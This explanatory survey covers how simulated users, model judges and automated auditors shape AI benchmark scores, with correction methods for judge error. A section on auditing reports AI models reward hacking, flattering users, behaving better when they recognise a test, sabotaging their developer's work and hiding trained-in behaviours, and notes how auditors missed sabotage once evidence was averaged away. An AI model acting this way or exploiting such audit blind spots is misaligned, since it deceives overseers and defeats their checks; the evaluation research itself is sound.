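| Shop (114) | 58.8% (GPT-5.4 mini) | 88.6% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Banking (97) | 41.2% (GPT-4.1 mini) | 45.8% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

Each user attempted each task only once, so chance explains some of the variation. It is unlikely to explain the gap on the shop tasks, where the same agent succeeded on 67 tasks with one user and 101 with another.

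Jain and Sandhu also had Claude Opus 4.8 check whether the users had followed their instructions. The most harmful mistake was straying from the customer's goal, for example by giving up early. When this happened, the agent's success rate was 51.5 percentage points lower on average. The most common mistake was giving information before the agent asked for it, but this lowered the success rate by only 4.3 points on average and didn't lower it at all in more than half of the comparisons.

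Volunteered details therefore rarely turned a failure into a success in this experiment. But GPT-5.5 is a strong agent and would probably have asked for most of them anyway. In successful conversations, it made about one fewer tool call when the user volunteered information. A weak agent might benefit much more, and a talkative user would then make the gap between weak and strong agents look smaller than it is. Testing this would require at least two agents, and Jain and Sandhu used one.

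*HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that can ask a person for help, gives more direct evidence that users differ in how much they contribute. On 60 tasks in the benchmark, an agent succeeded 8.3% of the time alone, 11.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the simulated user, and 21.7% with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user. The improvement over working alone was about four times as large with GPT-4.1 as with Claude Sonnet 4, but on so few tasks the difference between the two users is only six successes.

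Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on 115 shop tasks with four simulated users, running each three times. Average success ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer Claude may be a better user, or it may have seen the tasks in training. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a GPT-5.5 agent scored 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5 with GPT-5. The paper calls its simulated user stable because the standard deviation across users was only 2.2 points, but a 5-point difference is large enough to matter when two leading agents have similar scores.

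### Do comparisons between agents survive?

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether their main result depended on the simulated user. They had a model play someone who needed emotional support, and a judge rated how well the tested model avoided giving unwanted advice. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-4.1. When the researchers repeated the comparison with simulated users from three model families, the drop averaged 1.77 points and ranged from 1.38 to 2.22.

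GPT-5 therefore did worse whichever family played the user, which is good evidence that the decline was real. The size of the decline is less certain, because the largest of the three estimates was 60% bigger than the smallest. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) similarly found that models kept the same ranking when the researchers changed both the simulated user and the judge.

Agents' rankings sometimes change when the models in these roles are replaced. *Claw-Eval* (2026) also replaced the models in both roles at once, on 38 tasks that begin with a vague request. The table shows how many of these tasks each agent completed in all three attempts.

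| Agent | Claude Opus 4.6 as user and judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as user and judge | GPT-5.4 as user and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 | 24 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23 | 21 | 18 |

Claude came first in every column. Gemini led GPT-5.4 by two tasks but trailed it by five when GPT-5.4 played the user and the judge. With this replacement, Gemini's score fell by 12 tasks and GPT-5.4's by only 5, so the effect depended on the model being tested. This interaction may reflect a bias towards GPT-5.4's own outputs, a user that shares less information, or a stricter judge. Marking the old conversations with the new judge would help separate these causes because the user's messages would stay the same.

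### Simulated users compared with people

The experiments so far show that the choice of user affects the score, but not which user gives the most realistic one. To find out, Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks, three per task, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

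The agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose models as simulated users than with people. These models tended to be more polite than people and to give more information at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 29% of people's. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complex instructions, not to greater realism. A simulated user can therefore make the test too easy by being helpful or too hard by being incompetent, and one with both faults might match the human success rate by accident.

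Seshadri and colleagues found a smaller average difference but large errors on particular tasks. They chose 18 shop tasks on which GPT-4o, playing both agent and user, had success rates from 0% to 100% over five runs, balanced to average 50%. With US participants as users, the agent averaged 45.2%. On tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, its success rate fell to 39.0%. Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks may be luck, because the researchers used the same five runs to select the tasks and to calculate the simulated score.

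The agent's success rate also varied among people. It was 50.6% with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that wants to predict how its agent will perform therefore needs test users who resemble its customers.

Telling a model to behave more like a person may not make it a realistic simulated user. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, as they intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people do, and its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Profiles of individual users worked better in *SimulatorArena* (2025), where they brought simulated users' ratings of assistants closer to human ratings.

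### Auditors that write their own tests

An automated auditor is a model that talks to another model, the *target*, to find out whether it behaves badly. Anthropic released Petri, a widely used tool for this, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short description of what to investigate. The auditor then invents a scenario, plays the users, simulates the results of any tools the target tries to use, and adapts to the target's replies. A judge then rates the conversation for behaviours such as deception or *sycophancy* (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy). Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has since handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs.

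How much misbehaviour an auditor finds depends on the model's tendencies and the auditor's ability to create situations that reveal them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of situations of a certain kind. Auditor A creates such a situation in 10 of 100 conversations, and the more skilled auditor B does so in 40. A will find about 3 cases of misbehaviour and B about 12, although the model is the same.

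| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, misbehaves in 30% of these situations | 3 | 12 |
| Safer new model, misbehaves in 15% | 1.5 | 6 |
| Less safe new model, misbehaves in 60% | 6 | 24 |

If auditor A tests the old model and auditor B tests the safer new one, the number of recorded misbehaviours rises from 3 to 6, so misbehaviour seems to have doubled when it has halved. If B tests the old model and A tests a new one that misbehaves twice as often, the number falls from 12 to 6, and the new model appears to be an improvement.

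Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested two auditors on the same two targets in Petri. They ran 20 conversations for each combination, and three judges rated each conversation from 1 to 10. Reward hacking here means completing an impossible coding task with an unintended workaround, and sycophancy means supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user.

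| Behaviour | Target | GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | Grok 4.5 as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.68 | 3.85 |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.5 | 1.70 | 4.78 |
| Sycophancy | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.70 | 7.40 |
| Sycophancy | Grok 4.5 | 3.35 | 2.35 |

Both targets appeared almost free of reward hacking when GPT-5.6 was the auditor, but their reward hacking scores were much higher when Grok was. For sycophancy, replacing GPT-5.6 with Grok raised one target's score and lowered the other's, but both changes were small enough that they could be due to chance.

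A more capable model isn't necessarily a better auditor. Slater and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 for its capabilities and Grok for its weaker safeguards, and Grok's audits gave the higher reward-hacking scores. In tests of whether targets would follow harmful instructions, safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 from acting as the auditor in two of the three set-ups, so the researchers excluded its results for this behaviour. Counting the blocked tests as having found nothing would have made the targets seem safer than the evidence justified.

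The auditor's background material mattered even more than the choice of auditor. With Grok as both auditor and target, the average reward-hacking score was 1.32, 4.78 or 9.07, depending only on which documents the auditor received. These effects were inconsistent across behaviours. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found that giving auditors material from real deployments made their conversations much harder to distinguish from real use but did not significantly change the rate of reward hacking. When Slater and colleagues repeated that scenario, similar materials lowered scores for three of the four pairs on their ten-point scale. The differences were not significant with the yes-or-no grading that Kissane and colleagues used, possibly because that grading was too coarse to detect them.

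### When an audit finds little

A low score can mean that the target behaves well, that the auditor never created the right situation, or that the target recognised the test and behaved better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made the scenarios more realistic to reduce this last problem. Several targets then took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic thought this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave had become less obvious and some targets had missed them, so the lower scores did not show that the targets had become safer.

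To compare target models, Anthropic ran each one through the same 181 scenarios with two auditors and had three judges rate every conversation. This makes the comparison fairer, but Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly meaningful relative to one another, because their absolute level depends on how many scenarios give a target the chance to misbehave.

The most direct way to measure an auditor's skill is to test it on models with known faults. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and compared them with two versions without that training. The automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human researcher who also read the most suspicious conversations identified all five models correctly within two hours.

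The auditor had drawn out clear sabotage from the two saboteurs it missed, and the judge had usually flagged it in the individual conversations. But this evidence was lost when the system averaged and summarised about 2,100 conversations, many of which contained other odd behaviour. A better summary could have exposed more sabotage without any change to the models or the conversations. The comparison was also unusually hard, because the two harmless models behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic had released.

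*AuditBench* (2026) makes such tests repeatable with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An auditor's success rate on these models shows how often it misses a real fault. That rate depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Auditors did better on models that learned it from written documents than on models that learned it from examples of it. An auditor's success with planted faults may therefore be a poor guide to how often it would find faults that arise by accident in ordinary training.

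## Why scores from different papers cannot be subtracted

Suppose one paper reports that a model scored 50 on a benchmark, and a paper published a year later reports that the model's successor scored 66. It looks as if the models improved by 16 points. But the second paper used a newer judge, and if both judges had graded both models, the scores might have been these:

| | Old judge | New judge |
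|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 58 |
| New model | 54 | 66 |

The new model leads by 4 points with the old judge and by 8 with the new one. The 16-point difference comes from changing the model and the judge at once, so neither judge gives a lead that large. Changing the model first adds 4 points, and changing the judge then adds 12. In the other order, each change adds 8.

The two papers report only the 50 and the 66, so readers can't tell how the new judge would have scored the old model. It might have given the old model 70, which would put the new model 4 points behind by that judge's marks, or 50, which would put the new model 16 points ahead.

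The true gain could be 10 points, even though the gain is 4 points under the old judge and 8 under the new one. Suppose the old model answers 60% of the questions correctly and the new model answers 70%. If the old judge passes 66% of correct answers and 26% of wrong ones, while the new judge passes 90% and 10%, the models would get all four scores in the table.

### Offsets and interactions

Suppose the new judge had instead added a constant offset of 8 points to every score. The published scores would have been 50 and 62, and subtracting the offset from the second would leave the 4-point gap. One model graded by both judges would be enough to find the offset.

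In the table, however, the new judge adds 8 points to the old model and 12 to the new one. The interaction is the difference between these effects:

(66 − 54) − (58 − 50) = 4

Some interactions are regular enough to correct. If each judge has the same error rates for every model, as in the example above, scores from the new judge lie on a straight line when plotted against scores from the old one:

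new score = 58 + 2 × (old score − 50)

The new judge doubles the gap between any two models' scores but ranks the models in the same order. Two models graded by both judges are enough to find the line that converts old scores to new ones, and a third model that scored 60 with the old judge should score 78 with the new one.

When a judge's error rates differ between models, no single linear conversion between the old and new judges' scores fits every model, and the ranking can change. Suppose a third model scores 55 with the old judge and 60 with the new one, placing it first of the three under the old judge but second under the new. To compare it with the other two, researchers need scores for all three from the same judge.

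### How often the order survives

Several 2026 studies graded the same outputs with more than one judge, and most found similar rankings. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on military planning. Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a briefing, which GPT-5.6 graded against a list of requirements, with 1 as a perfect score. Gemini 3.1 Pro then regraded every briefing with the same instructions. For the sixteen main models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order.

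The paper describes the alternative judges as more lenient by a "roughly constant offset". In the published scores, Gemini's average effect was +0.033, but it ranged from −0.020 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to +0.083 for Qwen3.8-Max. Two of the models changed places:

| | GPT-5.6 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.434 | 0.441 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.410 | 0.493 |

Nemotron leads Qwen by 0.024 when GPT-5.6 is the judge and trails it by 0.052 when Gemini is. If one paper had reported Nemotron's score from GPT-5.6 and another had reported Qwen's from Gemini, Qwen would have seemed to lead by 0.059. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.08, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues warn that their test doesn't distinguish models with similar scores.

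Claude Opus 5 also graded a subset of briefings from ten of the models, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with GPT-5.6's. Two rankings of ten models can correlate this highly even if every model changes rank, with first and second swapping places, third and fourth swapping, and so on. With Claude as the judge, GPT-6 Astra overtook GLM-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from ninth to seventh.

The judges produced similar rankings even though their accuracy differed. Their kappas against the majority verdicts of four human planners were 0.54 for GPT-5.6, 0.43 for Gemini and 0.34 for Claude. A weaker judge can therefore rank models in nearly the same order as a stronger one, so agreement between two judges' rankings is poor evidence that either grades individual requirements well.

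*RefCraft* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides less direct evidence. Nine models built webpages from instructions and screenshots. Three judges scored the results of 32 tasks and produced similar patterns, but the paper doesn't give a correlation between their rankings. Its figure of 0.89 measures agreement between the benchmark's ranking, with Gemini as the judge, and a public ranking based on human votes. That is a reason to trust the ranking, but it doesn't measure the effect of replacing the judge.

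*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined a different use of judges. A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so scores no longer separate them. The researchers showed a judge two correct solutions to the same task and asked which came from the more capable model. They used many such verdicts to predict each model's ability on harder tasks.

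Switching to another of the three candidate judges typically changed the average squared error of these predictions by 0.30. The paper calls the method robust to the choice of judge because simpler methods did worse by a larger margin. But the average squared error with the chosen judges was 0.26, so a typical change was as large as the error. These figures describe errors in predicted ability, so they don't show whether the models' ranking stayed the same.

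### Close models and smooth rankings

Two judges' rankings agree most when the models being ranked differ widely in ability, and the same is true of agreement between judges and people. But developers more often need to know whether a new version is slightly better than the last one.

*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on pairs of models with similar performance and found that every judge's correlation with human rankings was "concerningly low". It also found that judges comparing every model's answers with those of one reference model ranked models well only within a certain range of ability, even if their overall correlation with humans was high. As models improve, they can move out of that range while the benchmark's published validation figure stays the same.

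The method of turning verdicts into a ranking can also hide disagreement. Many rankings use Elo-style ratings, which give each model a single number. If models A and B have ratings a and b, the predicted chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. No single set of ratings can represent this cycle. If all the pairs have the same number of comparisons, the best fit gives all three models the same rating and predicts 50% for each pair, just as it would if every pair had split its comparisons evenly.

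Feuer and colleagues examined this problem on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. On average, the marks for correctness, style and the other criteria left about 55% of the variation in the judges' overall verdicts unexplained. After the researchers converted the verdicts to Elo-style ratings, the same kind of analysis left almost no variation unexplained (R² = 0.998).

Some of this smoothing is legitimate, because an average over 500 questions should vary less than a single verdict. The unexplained variation may also include real qualities missing from the rubric. But a stable ranking doesn't show that the judges measured what the rubric describes, because two judges may produce the same stable ranking through a shared bias, such as favouring long answers.

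### One benchmark, several scores

LoCoMo is a set of long conversations with questions about what the speakers said. Companies use it to advertise AI memory systems, which store facts from past conversations and retrieve them for a language model. *Mem0* (2025) introduced one such system and reported that it consistently outperformed existing ones, with a model judge's score 26% higher in relative terms than that of OpenAI's system.

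Zep, a competitor included in the comparison, replied that the *Mem0* researchers had misconfigured its product. Zep reported a score of 75.14%, above Mem0's best result, using what it called a correct implementation. According to afx-team's *LoCoMo*, a page by the developers of another rival system, Mem0 then accused Zep of misconfiguring Mem0's product. The page also reports that an audit reduced a separate Zep claim from 84% to 58.44%. A 2026 ranking by Mem0 lists another Zep claim, of 94.7%.

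These scores may come from different versions of Zep's product, and the dispute was not mainly about the judge. Setup errors alone can change a score greatly. The afx-team page describes a user who ran Mem0's evaluation and got a score of about 0.20, because the platform had stamped the memories with the current date instead of the dates in the conversations.

Even without such errors, the published scores would be hard to compare. *SmartSearch* (2026) found that papers on memory systems used judges ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, with instructions that ranged from requiring a strict factual match to accepting a loosely similar meaning. The papers also used different scoring formulas and different parts of the dataset, from about 600 to 1,540 questions in size.

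*User as Code* (2026) measured how much changing only the judge affects scores. Gemini 3 Flash had graded the answers of seven memory systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 then regraded all of them with the same instructions. On LoCoMo, the scores Claude gave were 2 to 6 points lower, but the systems ranked in the same order. On LongMemEval, another memory benchmark, the difference was under 2 points.

These figures put rough limits on a comparison. Suppose Gemini gives one system 80 on LoCoMo and Claude gives another 70. If the same offsets apply, Gemini would have given the second system between 72 and 76, so it would trail by 4 to 8 points instead of 10. If Claude had given the second system 76, Gemini would have given it between 78 and 82, so either system could be ahead.

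LoCoMo scores may be especially sensitive to the choice of judge. In *Harness the Memory* (2026), four judges agreed less on LoCoMo (kappa of 0.68) than on a version of LongMemEval (0.89). *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations* (2026) also used four judges on LoCoMo. All four ranked the same method first but differed in how strictly they marked.

Penfield Labs reported in *We audited LoCoMo* that 6.4% of the answer key is wrong and that the judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. The benchmark rewarded vague answers that identified the right conversation but gave no specific fact from it. If all of two systems' wrong answers were of this kind and the judge accepted 63% of them, a real 10-point lead would shrink to 3.7 points, even if the judge passed every correct answer. A stricter judge would lower the scores of systems that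 answer vaguely the most, which is an interaction between judge and system.

Because of the errors in the key, a system that answered every question correctly would score about 93.6% with a judge that followed the key exactly. Mem0's ranking includes claims of 94.7% and 96.1%, so those systems must have matched some of the wrong answers in the key or benefited from a lenient judge.

### Regrading and common systems

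The most direct remedy is to save every output and have the new judge grade the old ones. In the opening example, the new judge would give the old model's saved answers 58, and the second paper could report a gain of 8 points with that judge. Regrading doesn't require access to the old model, which its developer may have withdrawn. It is also fairly cheap, and took 7,700 calls to Claude for *User as Code*. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released all their briefings and verdicts, so others can regrade the briefings with future judges.

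Researchers should also rerun the old judge, because some verdicts change by chance. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) reports that one judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at the setting meant to make its output most predictable. Such changes may cancel out in the total score, but without a rerun, researchers could mistake them for an effect of the new judge.

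With simulated users, automated auditors and many reward models, researchers have to rerun the old model instead of regrading its old outputs, and the model may have changed in the meantime. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a report published with the model, says that its figures for earlier models come from recent versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures in previous cards. Because the models being tested have changed, even an identical grader could give them different scores. To compare GPT-5.6 with earlier models, readers should use the figures in its card, not those in the older cards.

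If the old outputs are lost, researchers can estimate the judge's effect from other systems that both judges have graded. In *MA-Bench*, for example, GPT-5.6 gave Qwen3.8-Max 0.410, and Gemini gave the other nineteen models 0.030 more on average than GPT-5.6 did. Adding that difference predicts a Gemini score of 0.440 for Qwen3.8-Max, but the actual score was 0.493. Across all twenty models, predictions made this way are typically off by about 0.02, while neighbours in the ranking are only about 0.014 apart. The correction is good enough to compare models at opposite ends of the ranking, but not neighbours.

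The common systems should include some as strong as the new ones. In the saturation study, researchers calibrated each judge on models of known ability, and removing the strongest of those models did much more harm than removing the weakest. Using several common systems is better than using one because it also shows how much the judge's effect varies. Four judges gave nearly the same ranking in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), but the paper still advises against claiming that one system outranks another when their scores are within one or two points on a ten-point scale.

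### Naming the judge, the prompt and the parser

These corrections are impossible if a paper says only that "GPT-4" did the grading. Other researchers need the exact version of the judge, its full instructions, the questions used, the parser (the software that reads the verdict from the judge's text), and the formula that turns verdicts into a score.

Grading instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 softer grading rules, its kappa with the human planners fell from 0.54 to 0.46. When Wang and colleagues tried a single overall rating of each webpage instead of their detailed checklist and scoring formula, scores for the same webpages rose by 42.3 points out of 100. The best model's official score on that benchmark was 52.12. Two papers could therefore use the same benchmark and the same judge and still report scores that are barely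 comparable if their grading instructions differ.

The parser can affect scores in *MA-Bench*, where the judge lists only the requirements a briefing fails and the software treats every other requirement as passed. If the judge's reply were cut short, the briefing could get credit for requirements the judge hadn't reached, so the software rejects badly formed replies and requests new ones. A team that copied the judge and the prompt but left out this check could get different scores.

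Some of these precautions can be automatic. Grynets and colleagues built a testing system that stores the conditions of each measurement with its result and blocks comparisons between results from different conditions.

### Why a frozen judge becomes too weak

Another way to keep scores comparable is to never change the judge. This is easiest with an open-weight model, because anyone can download and keep its parameters, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it offers only through its own service. Small models trained for grading are attractive because they are cheap to run. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that these small models can outperform much larger general-purpose models as judges.

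But the models under test keep improving while the frozen judge doesn't. Suppose an old model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its successor answers the same 80 and 10 harder ones. The frozen judge grades the 80 easier answers correctly, but it can follow only 4 of the 10 harder solutions and marks the other 6 wrong. The successor therefore scores 84 instead of 90, and the measured gain is 4 points instead of 10. A frozen judge can also err in the other direction, by passing mistakes that have become too subtle for it to detect.

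A historical test in the saturation study resembles this situation. Judges from late 2024 assessed models released in early 2025, when the first reasoning models in the study appeared. In mathematics, the judges underestimated all five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the study's ability scale, while the best and worst models from late 2024 were only about 1.8 units apart. The average squared error was 6.20 for the reasoning models and 0.24 for the three other new models. The error fell to 3.37 when the reasoning text was hidden, but that reduction could be due to chance.

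The test doesn't establish whether the judges were too weak to judge the new solutions correctly, because their calibration was also out of date. The researchers had calibrated them on models from late 2024, none of which worked like the new ones. A separate test on science questions used models from two different periods for calibration. Predictions were worse for models released further from the calibration period, whether earlier or later. A new model's greater capability did not by itself increase the error. Unfamiliar methods may therefore make a judge outdated as much as greater ability does.

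Whatever the cause, a benchmark's maintainers eventually have to replace the judge. It is safest to do this while the old judge still works, because both judges can then grade the same outputs for a while and the maintainers can publish both sets of scores. The overlap links later scores to earlier ones, but each replacement adds some error. If each link had an independent error of 0.02, as in the *MA-Bench* example, a comparison across four replacements would have an error of about 0.04.

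## Estimating quality with the grader's errors removed

Researchers can convert each judge's score into an estimate of the share of the subject's answers that are really correct, instead of linking each judge to the one before it. To do this, they have to measure each judge's errors on answers that people have labelled.

### Solving for the true rate

Rearranging the formula for a pass-or-fail judge's expected score q gives the true rate t:

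t = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the earlier example, judge C passed 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, for a score of 0.73. The formula gives (0.73 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.60, which is the true rate. It also corrects the other three judges' scores, which range from 0.50 to 0.62, to 0.60. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in epidemiology in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

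Researchers rarely know a judge's error rates exactly. They estimate them from a *calibration set*, a collection of answers with trusted human labels that the judge also grades. This adds uncertainty, which Lee and colleagues include in the variance of the corrected score. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, it is

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + t² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

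Here n is the number of answers in the test, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration set. Suppose judge C grades 1,000 test answers, and the calibration set has 100 wrong and 100 correct answers. The corrected score is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 points. The uncorrected score is 73%, with a narrower interval of ±3 points that misses the true rate. Grading unlimited extra test answers would only narrow the corrected interval to ±8 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. With the more accurate judge D, the same 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers would give an interval of ±5 points.

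Lee and colleagues tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena. They used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the win rates of six models, with 10% of the human votes as the calibration set. The correction reduced the bias for all six, and at least 95% of the intervals contained the true win rate. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

The people who label a calibration set could label the subject's answers instead, and the average of their verdicts may be more precise than the corrected score. Suppose a judge can grade unlimited answers and is equally accurate on correct and wrong ones. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected score can be more precise than the human average only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time improves precision only if the subject's true accuracy is between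 about 17% and 83%, so it wouldn't help measure a subject that answers 90% of questions correctly. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

The correction also works for scales with more than two marks, but it needs an error rate for every way the judge can mistake one mark for another. A six-point scale has 30 such rates. In a simulation of conference reviewing, the judge gave a "weak accept" to 312 papers when only 250 deserved it. Correcting the scores with 200 labelled papers reduced the estimate to 265.

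### When two models share a calibration set

Because human labels are expensive, evaluators may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model. This works as long as those rates stay the same, even if the new model is much better or worse than the one that wrote the calibration answers.

Suppose a new model is no more accurate than the old one, but its wrong answers are more convincing. Judge C now passes 50% of them instead of 40%, so the new model's score is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.77. Correcting this with the old error rates gives (0.77 − 0.40) / 0.55, or about 0.67, although the true accuracy is still 0.60. The correction therefore produces a false gain of about 7 points, compared with 4 points in the uncorrected scores.

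Fiedler derived a general formula for this error:

error = [t × (change in TPR) + (1 − t) × (change in FPR)] / (old TPR − old FPR)

In the example, this is 0.40 × 0.10 / 0.55, or about 0.07. The denominator is Youden's J, so the same change in error rates has a larger effect when the judge is poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

The error was large in Fiedler's comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which used Mistral Large as the judge. The questions were multiple choice, so the answer key gave the models' true accuracy. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

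| Method | Biology (true lead 4.8) | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Both corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |

In biology, Gemma was actually ahead of Qwen, but the shared calibration put it 33 points behind. Mistral Large, the grader, passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so the formula treated many of Gemma's correct answers as wrong. Calibrating separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

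In the mathematics result, sharing a calibration set produced a confident lead for the wrong model, even though the difference in J between the two models was not statistically significant. A non-significant difference therefore does not establish that models can share a calibration set. Checking also requires labels for both models, which reduces the amount of labelling saved by sharing. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and the difference in J with its confidence interval. If these look bad, researchers should weaken their claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

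Measuring error rates separately for different kinds of answers can help. Lee and colleagues suggest separate rates for short and long answers, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method that lets the judge's performance vary between groups of outputs. Separate rates would correct the false gain if the convincing wrong answers were mostly long, but not if they looked like all the others.

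### Subtracting the judge's average error

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects a score without estimating the true-pass and false-pass rates separately. People label a random sample of the subject's own answers, and the judge grades the same sample. The judge's average error on that sample is then subtracted from its score on the unlabelled answers:

estimate = judge's average on unlabelled answers − (judge's average − human average on labelled answers)

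Suppose judge C passes 73% of 1,000 unlabelled answers. In a labelled sample of 100, people pass 58 answers and the judge passes 72, so the judge's pass rate is 14 points too high. Subtracting this error gives an estimate of 73 − 14 = 59%. Human labels alone would have given 58%, but the judge passed a slightly smaller share of the labelled answers than of the unlabelled ones, which suggests that the labelled answers were a little worse.

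If the judge is poor, this adjustment can add more noise than it removes. A later version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge less weight when its verdicts correlate less with the human ones. With the best choice of weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone.

PPI normally needs labels for each subject's answers, because the judge's average error depends on how many of them are correct. If the calibration set came from a weaker model that answered 30% of questions correctly, judge C would pass 56.5% of its answers, an average error of 26.5 points. Subtracting this error from the subject's 73% pass rate would give 46.5% instead of the correct 60%. The correction formula would still give 60%, because the judge's true-pass and false-pass rates are the same for both models. Fiedler proved that adapting PPI to share a calibration set between models turns it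 into the correction formula, with the same division by J.

In Fiedler's experiment, PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, divided between the two models. It estimated Gemma's lead in mathematics at −0.9 points, with an interval that included the true value. In biology it ranked the models correctly but overestimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7. The overestimate may be partly because Gemma happened to do better on the calibration questions than on the test questions.

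### How many human labels a judge can save

The value of a judge in PPI depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the human ones. With unlimited unlabelled answers, each human label is worth up to

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. For judge C in the example, ρ² is about 0.37, so 100 human labels are worth about 158. For judge D it is about 0.80, so 100 labels are worth about 510.

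Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the subject's answers. The judge can then save at most half the human labels. The proof assumes that human and judge verdicts are both pass or fail, that the judge is right at least half the time, and that people label a random sample. It covers every unbiased estimator that uses only the verdicts.

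The limit exists because, when the subject and the judge are both rarely wrong, it is hard to tell whether a rejection is due to the subject's mistake or the judge's. Suppose the subject gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge gets 900 of its 1,000 verdicts right. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers, and its 100 mistakes are all rejections of correct answers. A rejected answer is then as likely to be right as wrong, and each human label is as informative as 1.8 labels would be without the judge. If the judge instead passes 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 correct ones, that figure falls to 1.25.

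The limit rises if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the subject. If it makes half as many, each label used with the judge is worth at most four used without it. A judge can save many labels when checking an answer is much easier than finding one, or when a strong model judges a weak one. Evaluators most need help when a new model is better than any available judge, and a judge saves the fewest labels in that case.

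Real savings were often below the limit. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues graded one model's answers using another's as the key. This saved more than half the labels only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Replacing pass-or-fail verdicts with the judge's probabilities helped a little. On MT-Bench, using GPT-4 as the judge saved nearly half the labels for some models, but never more than half.

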